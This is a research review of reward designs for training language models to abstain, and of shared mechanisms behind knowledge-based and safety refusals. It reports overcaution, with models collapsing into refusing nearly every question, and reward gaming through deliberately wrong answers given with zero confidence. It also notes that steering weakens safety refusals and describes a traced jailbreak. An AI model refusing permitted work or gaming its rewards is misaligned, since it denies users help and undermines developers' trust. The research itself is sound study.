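| GRPO, right-or-wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
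| GRPO, three-valued | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with right-or-wrong training, training with the three-valued reward led to about five fewer wrong answers for each correct answer lost. The model was still more accurate than before training. The difference between the two rewards was larger when the model had no documents to read. Across four datasets, right-or-wrong training raised Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers from 23% to 29%, but also raised its wrong answers from 61% to 71%, because the model almost stopped abstaining. Training with the three-valued reward instead reduced wrong answers to 13% and correct answers to 19%.

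Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. At −0.5, Llama abstained on 15% of questions and got 27% wrong. At +0.5, it abstained on 34% and got 16% wrong, but correct answers fell to about 50%. They conclude that a reward of zero is best. However, they score each setting by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which equals the average reward when abstaining earns zero, so this is the expected result. A hospital might well prefer +0.5 because it led to fewer wrong answers.

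### When a model learns to abstain on everything

Fixed rewards can also fail badly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions with an added "I don't know" option. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1. The table compares the results with the formula's threshold for each abstention reward. The test set had only about 100 questions.

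| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Granite abstained on every question once abstaining earned 0.3, probably including some that were worth answering. It had got only 47% of questions right when it had to answer, but when abstaining earned zero, it answered 21 questions and got 15 (71%) right, which is above the 65% threshold.

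Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call this an "abstention trap" and attribute it to the groups of responses that GRPO compares. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with two abstentions and six errors, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each error −0.58. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these advantages are the same whether abstaining earns 0 or −0.9. Such groups far outnumber those that discourage abstention, so the model learns to abstain before it has had much chance to find correct answers. When Gao and colleagues used the three-valued reward with a batch size of 64, Llama 3.1 8B soon abstained on every question. Every response in a group then gets the same reward, so all advantages are zero and learning stops. With larger batches, accuracy still dipped early, but the model didn't end up abstaining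 on every question.

Even a small reward for refusing can lead a model to refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search engine. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal 0.05, so answering had the higher expected reward whenever the model had more than a 5% chance of being correct. When training started directly from the instruction-tuned model, the model ended up refusing 99.9% of questions and answering none correctly. Searching takes many steps and refusing takes one, so the model presumably found the small but certain reward for refusing first. A copy that had first learned to search from 5,000 worked examples avoided this outcome even with a refusal reward of 0.2. It refused 24% of questions and answered 49% correctly.

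### Why the KL penalty doesn't prevent the collapse

One might expect the KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point, where it answered most questions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show mathematically why it may not. Let a be the probability of answering, v the raw score behind it, v₀ that score before training, and m the average gain from answering instead of abstaining. The push on v is

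a(1 − a) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

The term with β comes from the KL penalty and pulls v back toward v₀. But both terms include the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. So once the model has nearly stopped answering, neither the reward nor the penalty does much to make it answer more often.

This would do no harm for a single question, because m is positive whenever the question is worth answering, but it becomes a problem when many questions share the parameters that decide whether to answer. In one of Che and colleagues' simulations, the model has a 90% chance of being right on easy questions and 20% on hard ones. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.5, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 82%. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, while answering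 a hard one loses 3.4. If the two kinds are equally common, the downward pressure on the shared answer rate from hard questions is more than seven times the upward pressure from easy ones. The trained model answered no questions, although the best policy in the simulation answers 47% of them.

In this example, average reward would rise from −1.475 per question to zero if the model went from answering every question to answering none.

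Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse into refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B by making its first token a choice between answering and refusing. They followed 500 questions that the model answered correctly at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from essentially 1 to below 0.01 in all three runs. It remained just as accurate when forced to answer, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. In a control run that removed only the reward signal from hard questions, the median stayed at 1. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, kept refusing for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the questions.

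In GRPO, if a group contains one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if correct and −2.65 if wrong, however large the penalty for errors. At low answer rates, a developer who sets a penalty of 4.5 to get a confidence threshold of 82% for answering would therefore get a threshold of 50%.

The theory predicts collapse under a fixed penalty only if answering every question would lose points on average, and Che and colleagues built their training data to meet that condition. They suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse partly because curated questions and retrieved documents made answering gain points on average. That can't be the whole explanation, because without documents Qwen2.5-7B started with 31% of CRAG questions right and 48% wrong, and it still answered about a third of them after TruthRL. Che and colleagues' models also had to choose between answering and abstaining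 with a single token, and nobody knows how well the analysis fits models that refuse in their own words partway through a response.

If a model rarely abstains before reinforcement learning, rewarding abstention may have little effect. On open-ended mathematics, Granite almost never abstained before training, so Jha and colleagues' reward had no abstentions to reinforce, and the trained model never abstained. A preliminary round of supervised fine-tuning, in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", raised abstentions to 39%, but correct answers fell from 46% to 35%.

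### Rewards that depend on the question

A fixed reward can be too generous for easy questions and too harsh for hard ones, so Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, varies it. KARL uses the group of sampled responses as a rough test of what the model knows. If at least one response in the group is correct, correct answers earn +1, and errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and errors −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use plain right-or-wrong rewards. When a group has no correct answer, these rewards give no response an advantage, so they don't push the model toward abstaining. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward.

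The results below are for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: none | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right-or-wrong | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Three-valued | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: none | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Three-valued | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

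KARL kept more correct answers than the three-valued reward in both models, but it also left more wrong ones. Which method did better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, KARL scores higher for Llama (26 points against 23) and lower for Qwen (2 against 7). Gao and colleagues report that KARL scores higher for both models on their own reliability score, which penalises heavy abstention.

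The extra errors follow from KARL's design. In the earlier group with one correct answer out of eight, KARL gives abstaining an advantage of −0.38, the same as under right-or-wrong rewards, which encourages the model to answer a question it usually gets wrong. When Gao and colleagues used only right-or-wrong rewards in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining entirely, and the second stage couldn't reverse this because there were no abstentions to reward.

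After their search agent refused every question, Zhang and colleagues based the refusal reward on how often the model had answered each question correctly before abstention training. If that share is q, refusing earns 1 − q^γ, so a smaller γ leads the model to attempt more questions. With γ = 0.2, refusing has a higher expected reward than attempting only when q is below about 25%. Another term lowers the refusal reward when the model refuses more questions in a batch than those shares predict. For the model that had first learned to search, correct answers fell from 55.2% to 52.9% and wrong ones from about 44% to 28%. The fixed reward of 0.2 had left about as many wrong answers but only 48.8% correct ones, about four fewer per hundred questions.

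Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, leave the three-valued reward alone and adjust the advantage of abstentions afterwards:

A_abstain ← A_abstain + (1 − 2p̂)

Here p̂ is the share of attempts in the group that were correct. In the group with one correct and five wrong answers, p̂ is 1/6, and the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.71 to 1.37. In the group with four correct and two wrong, it falls from −0.30 to −0.63. Raising the reward for abstaining instead would also change the group's mean and standard deviation. In the first group, this would reduce the advantage of the one correct answer from 2.12 to 1.54, even though correct answers are most worth reinforcing when they are rare. When Pan and colleagues tried that version, accuracy was 0.8 points lower.

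The gains from TIAR are small. With Llama 3.1 8B, it beat the plain three-valued reward on only 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, measured by an F1 score that balances missed abstentions against unnecessary ones. On unanswerable mathematics it did slightly worse (77.6 against 78.9). Each result comes from a single training run of 20 steps, so chance could account for much of the difference.

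### Scoring stated confidence

Che and colleagues prefer to stop treating abstention as something the model chooses during training. Their model answers every question and gives a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the developer later hides answers whose confidence is below a threshold. The reward is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared error is the Brier score, which weather forecasters use. A model with a 30% chance of being right does best on that part by reporting 0.3, which earns 0.79 on average, while reporting 0.9 earns 0.43. And because the model always gives a confidence, it can't fall silent and lose its training signal.

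The correctness term α · Y is meant to remove the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Without it, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and receive the full reward of 1, while an honest attempt would earn 0.79 on average. Che and colleagues show that α must be greater than 1 for greater accuracy to increase the reward at every level of knowledge. They used α = 2, which raises the average reward for the honest attempt to 1.39 and leaves the reward for the deliberate error at 1.

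This reward was also used on the same kind of data that had led the 1.5-billion-parameter model to stop answering. It raised the share of questions on which the model's confidence exceeded the threshold from 47% to about 80%, and raised accuracy from 43% to 69%. The average squared error of the model's confidence fell only from 0.27 to 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always reporting 0.5. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an error of 0.05 and 94% accuracy, though in a single run.

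A small linear readout calculated these models' confidence from their internal state after the prompt; the models didn't state it in words. Che and colleagues credit Damani and colleagues (2025) with a similar reward for reported confidence, but they also cite evidence that the confidence models express tracks their commitment to an answer more than its correctness. Their own results don't show whether a chat model would learn to write "I'm about 60% sure" only when its answer has about a 60% chance of being correct.

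### Prompts that do not invite abstention

Song, Jha and their colleagues all told their models that "I don't know" was an acceptable reply. Ordinary users rarely do this, and the instruction alone can greatly change how often a model answers. Before any training, Che and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model answered 91% of the questions it was able to answer when it had no option to abstain, and 51% when it had one. None of these studies' main results compare a trained model's behavior with and without the instruction.

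There is better evidence that abstention carries over to new subjects, where it can reduce accuracy. After training on factual questions with the three-valued reward, Gao and colleagues' Llama model abstained on 28% of the reasoning problems in BIG-Bench Hard, and its accuracy there fell from 64% to 53%. KARL limited the loss to two points. On GSM8K, neither method reduced Llama's accuracy.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test on ordinary requests. For short questions, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for an error. Wrong answers by Qwen3-4B fell from 66% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 71% to 13% on SimpleQA. The paper plots only one training run, of a different model, in which errors fell before accuracy rose. This suggests that a model learns to abstain faster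 than it learns to recall. Neither model stopped answering, although the refusal reward was twice the one that had led Zhang and colleagues' search agent to do so. Both models had already had extensive post-training, which may have helped.

When asked to write biographies, the trained Qwen model refused about 30% of the time. The share of supported claims rose from 29% to 76%, and the average number of claims per response fell from 17 to 8. Wang and colleagues see this as caution carrying over from short questions to long answers. But they had also trained the model on long answers, with a reward that required every claim to be supported. A refusal could meet that requirement because it makes no claims, so the model may have learned to refuse biographies directly from the long-answer training.

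## Do refusing harm and admitting ignorance share a mechanism?

"I can't help with that" and "I don't know" both withhold an answer, and a model might produce them with many of the same internal mechanisms. If it does, training one can change the other. Adding safety data could make the model also decline trivia questions, and making it state facts more readily could weaken its refusals of harmful requests.

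### Directions in activation space

Activation space is the space of all possible hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer. To find a direction for refusal, researchers run the model on prompts it should decline and on prompts it should answer, then subtract the average hidden states:

d = average h(prompts to decline) − average h(prompts to answer)

Anthropic's persona vector for hallucination is one such direction. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way.

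Suppose each hidden state in a model has three numbers, the first representing declining in general, the second missing knowledge and the third harm. If the direction for admitting ignorance is (5, 3, 0) and the direction for refusing harm is (5, 0, 3), their cosine similarity is 25/34, or about 0.74. Training that moves hidden states along either direction also makes the model more likely to decline for the other reason, but training that changes only the second number does not affect safety refusals. High similarity therefore means that interference is possible, but not inevitable. It can also be misleading, because the shared part might only represent that a question is odd and have no effect on whether the model answers.

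### Matched questions about ignorance and harm

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directions using 213 sets of four prompts. The prompts in each set share a topic and nearly the same wording. In one set, all four prompts are questions about how to find a phone number.

| Reason to decline | Prompt to decline | Matching prompt to answer |
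|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Number of a fictional character | Number of the Library of Congress |
| Harm | Number of a named woman in the user's building | Number of the building's management office |

They tested chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a copy of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. In all six models, the two directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 in the layer where they agreed most. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama's hidden states, usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. Two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, had similarities of 0.78 and 0.72.

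Son and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a hidden state. A probe trained to tell harmful requests from their harmless counterparts also told unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. But a probe trained on unanswerable questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on harmful requests, where guessing would give 50%.

They conclude that a model first selects refusal through a shared mechanism and selects the reason later. This fits the final layers, where the shared direction favours words such as "sorry" and suppresses "sure", while the difference between the two directions separates words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". Adding either direction to the hidden states also made the models decline more questions that they would normally answer, with a strong effect in Llama and only a slight one in Gemma.

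The probe results may be lopsided because of the prompts rather than how models refuse. The probe for unanswerable questions was 95% to 96% accurate on its own kind of prompt, perhaps because it had learned to detect made-up names. That cue would be useless on harmful requests, which could explain why the probe transferred poorly to them.

The prompts also leave out the cases that matter most for hallucination. Son and colleagues kept a set only if all six models declined the two prompts they should decline and answered the other two, so the final sets contain no fabricated answers. The unanswerable questions mostly concern things that are fictional, nonexistent or impossible to verify. These may differ from questions about facts the model has half learned, such as a real person's birthday.

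Refusals on other grounds look less alike. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests with missing details and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were nearly perpendicular. The prompts came from different datasets, so differences in topic may have lowered the similarities.

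Even so, adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse harmful and harmless prompts alike. The directions mainly changed the style of the refusals. For example, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while some of the safety directions produced moral judgements. At the strength that Joad and colleagues report for Gemma, the model refused at least 92% of both types of prompt whichever direction they added, which leaves little room for refusal rates to differ. When they removed a safety direction instead, some refusals on other grounds remained. This suggests that the different kinds of refusal share a core mechanism but that each also has separate parts.

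### Which refusal to train first

Son and colleagues further trained models on two datasets, one to make a model abstain when it lacks knowledge and the other to make it refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones that look harmful. They tried training on the datasets in both orders.

| Model and training | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA wrong | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
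|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B: original | 63% | 63% | 20% | 26% |
| Abstention, then safety | 62% | 57% | 12% | 15% |
| Safety, then abstention | 47% | 42% | 8% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B: original | 69% | 45% | 30% | 35% |
| Abstention, then safety | 70% | 45% | 12% | 18% |
| Safety, then abstention | 61% | 41% | 15% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B: original | 71% | 68% | 20% | 83% |
| Abstention, then safety | 70% | 67% | 9% | 32% |
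| Safety, then abstention | 60% | 44% | 11% | 84% |

Training abstention first was clearly better than training it second. It cut wrong answers by at least 39% in every model and lost few correct ones. The reverse order damaged general knowledge and left the models refusing most harmless XSTest prompts. Mixing the two datasets in a single run also gave lower MMLU scores and fewer correct TriviaQA answers than training abstention first.

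Son and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses answers in general before abstention training can make refusals more selective. Which data came last may also matter. Abstention training alone raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 26% to 60% in Llama and from 35% to 55% in Qwen, but lowered them in Gemma. If the safety data come second, their helpful answers to harmless prompts that look harmful can reverse that increase.

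Abstention training alone also made all three models refuse more of the harmful requests in AdvBench, by 10 to 13 percentage points. This is better evidence of a link than the cosine similarity, because training on one kind of refusal changed how the models responded to prompts that call for the other.

### Steering towards truthfulness

Mahmoud and colleagues found that steering Llama 3 8B away from false answers weakened its safety refusals, which suggests a different kind of link. To find the steering direction, they fine-tuned a tiny add-on to the model on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. They then steered the model the opposite way and tested it on held-out questions. The table covers the full range of steering strengths.

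| Steering | TruthfulQA score | AdvBench: harmful answered | StrongREJECT: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards false answers, strength 1 | 10.7 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| None | 14.4 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Away from false answers, strength 1 | 13.8 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Strength 2 | 15.6 | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Strength 3 | 20.2 | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| Strength 4 | 23.0 | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| Strength 5 | 26.1 | 74.8% | 66.5% |

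The model's refusals gave way between strengths 2 and 3, and most of the gain in truthfulness came beyond that point.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. They switched heads off one at a time and measured whether each had been supporting the true answer or the false one, then did the same for refusals and harmful answers. Some of the heads that supported false answers also supported refusals, and steering weakened both effects. But they identified the refusal heads using harmful requests that the model had already stopped refusing because of the steering. That choice favours heads that the steering affects, so the overlap may look larger than it is.

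Strong steering can also cause damage that has little to do with a shared mechanism. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steer2Edit* that steering applies the same change across a whole hidden state, although only a few components may govern the behaviour, so it can interfere with unrelated features. Moving the hidden states equally far in random directions would help show how much of the lost safety is specific to truthfulness.

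The effect occurs with more than one method and in large models as well as small ones. Mahmoud and colleagues tested two published techniques for making models more truthful, and both raised harmful compliance in Llama 3 8B. They also applied one of them to Llama 2 chat models, which then answered 26% of AdvBench's harmful requests at 7 billion parameters, 9% at 13 billion and 21% at 70 billion. Without the rates before the intervention, these figures don't show how much it changed each model. All of these experiments altered a model while it was running, which may not resemble ordinary training.

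TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, was also the only measure of truthfulness. A model could stop repeating misconceptions without becoming more likely to say when it doesn't know a fact, such as a stranger's birthday.

Abstention training made models refuse more harmful requests, while truthfulness steering made a model refuse fewer. These results may only seem contradictory, because a model can become more truthful either by declining to guess or by giving a correct answer it would otherwise have withheld. If declining to guess and refusing harmful requests share part of a mechanism, the first change would strengthen safety refusals and the second would weaken them. No experiment described here tested both changes on the same model.

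### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a way to fine-tune a model on harmless data without weakening its refusals. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the heads that seemed to serve both purposes, it helped them separate features linked to refusal from features linked to false answers. At each training step they then removed the part of the gradient g that lay along the refusal features:

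g_new = g − (projection of g onto the refusal features)

If the gradient is (3, 4) and the refusal features lie along the first axis, the model trains on (0, 4).

Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on commonsense questions with ordinary LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%. But harmful compliance on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 2.9%, and the score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell from 34.8 to 33.2. With the refusal features protected, accuracy reached 83%, harmful compliance was 0.6% and the TruthfulQA score rose to 36.5. Qwen2.5 7B also gained two points on TruthfulQA, while its harmful compliance stayed close to the original level.

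The new method had an advantage, since it used 200 harmful prompts that ordinary fine-tuning didn't have. But when the researchers protected randomly chosen features instead, harmful compliance was 3.1%, so the choice of features seems to matter. The results show that a developer can fine-tune a model without giving up safety or truthfulness, at least for this kind of data. The researchers didn't combine the method with strong truthfulness steering, so they didn't test whether it would prevent the collapse under that steering.

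### Circuits behind "I don't know"

A direction shows how internal states differ, but not which parts of the model produce the response. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model say it has too little information, unless features for familiar names and known answers suppress the circuit. These features become active when a user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, so Claude answers, but they stay inactive for the unknown Michael Batkin, and Claude declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

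The circuit can also misfire naturally. If a name activates Claude's known-name features but the model has no other information about the person, those features still suppress the default, and the model makes something up. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that errors about famous people are hard to distinguish from correct recall from a model's internal states.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) found features in a base model that detect whether it can recall facts about a name. The same features affected refusals in the chat version, so fine-tuning appears to have repurposed an existing mechanism.

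The circuit responds to familiarity, which can't explain safety refusals, because Claude declines to explain how to make a bomb even though bombs are familiar to it. Any mechanism the two kinds of refusal share must therefore act after the model has assessed familiarity or harm.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined how models with 3 to 14 billion parameters make the final choice between answering and abstaining. Before the model writes anything, they compare the raw score of the likeliest token that would begin an answer with that of the likeliest token that would begin an abstention:

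margin = score of best answering token − score of best abstaining token

On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, meaning the best answering token was about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one. The model answered. Across ten models and three benchmarks, the margin favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions. Its sign matched the model's choice to answer or abstain in about 98% of cases.

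A model's raw scores are the sum of contributions from its attention heads and other layers, so Nguyen and colleagues could look for the components that mattered most to the margin. These components were typically about 5% of the total. Those that promote answering tended to act earlier, and those that promote abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse answering's lead. Making the abstaining components up to three times as strong cut answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but it also raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 42%. A small classifier that read each component's contribution separately reduced those mistaken abstentions to 13%, which suggests that adding the contributions together loses useful information.

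This timing seems to conflict with Son and colleagues' account, in which refusal is determined fairly early in the network. They found that the two refusal directions were most similar a quarter to halfway through the network, whereas the abstaining components had most of their effect in roughly the last fifth. Both findings can be true if the middle layers detect a problem with a question and later layers determine the response. The choice of questions also matters, because Son and colleagues excluded every question that any of their models failed to decline.

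Safety refusals can also come late. In one jailbreak that Anthropic traced, Claude recognised that the request was dangerous but finished a sentence of its harmful answer before refusing, partly because other features promoted grammatical and coherent text. This similarity doesn't show that refusing harm and admitting ignorance share a circuit. Nguyen and colleagues studied only unanswerable questions and treated harmful requests as a separate matter. Applying their method to harmful requests would show whether the same components control both decisions.

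### Training on safety data alone

Shared directions and overlapping heads show that interference is possible, but not whether ordinary safety training makes a model hallucinate more or less. Testing that requires training a model on safety data alone and then asking it factual questions, which Son and colleagues did while choosing their training order. The table gives their results before and after safety training. The last column is calculated from their figures.

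| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | 63% → 49% | 20% → 19% | 17% → 32% | 24% → 28% |
| Llama 3 8B: Natural Questions | 27% → 15% | 42% → 27% | 31% → 58% | 61% → 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B: TriviaQA | 45% → 39% | 30% → 21% | 25% → 40% | 40% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B: Natural Questions | 13% → 15% | 52% → 30% | 35% → 55% | 80% → 67% |
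| Gemma 2 9B: TriviaQA | 68% → 45% | 20% → 13% | 12% → 42% | 22% → 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B: Natural Questions | 26% → 19% | 34% → 28% | 40% → 53% | 56% → 60% |

In all six comparisons, safety training led the models to decline more factual questions and give fewer wrong answers over all questions. It did not consistently make the answers they gave more reliable. Among the questions the models attempted, the error rate rose in three comparisons, fell in two and barely changed in one.

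The number of correct answers lost in avoiding wrong ones varied widely. Per 100 questions, Llama lost about 15 correct answers on TriviaQA and avoided less than one wrong answer, while Qwen avoided about 22 wrong answers on Natural Questions and gave slightly more correct ones. Training may have erased some of the facts behind the lost answers, since all three models also scored lower on MMLU, with Gemma falling from 71% to 57%.

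The results also count against the idea that a single internal mechanism controls every refusal. The models declined more factual questions but refused fewer harmless XSTest prompts, with Llama's refusal rate on those prompts falling from 26% to 12%. The safety data explicitly taught them to answer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but this evidently didn't stop them from declining more trivia questions. Deniz and colleagues saw the opposite combination in Claude 3.5, which often refused harmless prompts but rarely abstained.

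This is early evidence from one safety dataset. The comparison has no control model trained on a similar amount of ordinary data, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning itself. Some of the baseline figures are also puzzling. The original Llama 3 8B refused only 21% of AdvBench's harmful requests here, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues found that it gave unsafe answers to less than 1%. The two groups used different judges, and a response can be safe without being a refusal, but these differences can't easily explain such a large gap.

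A stronger test would include such a control model and require both models to answer every question they had declined. This would separate the facts the models had lost from those they could still produce.
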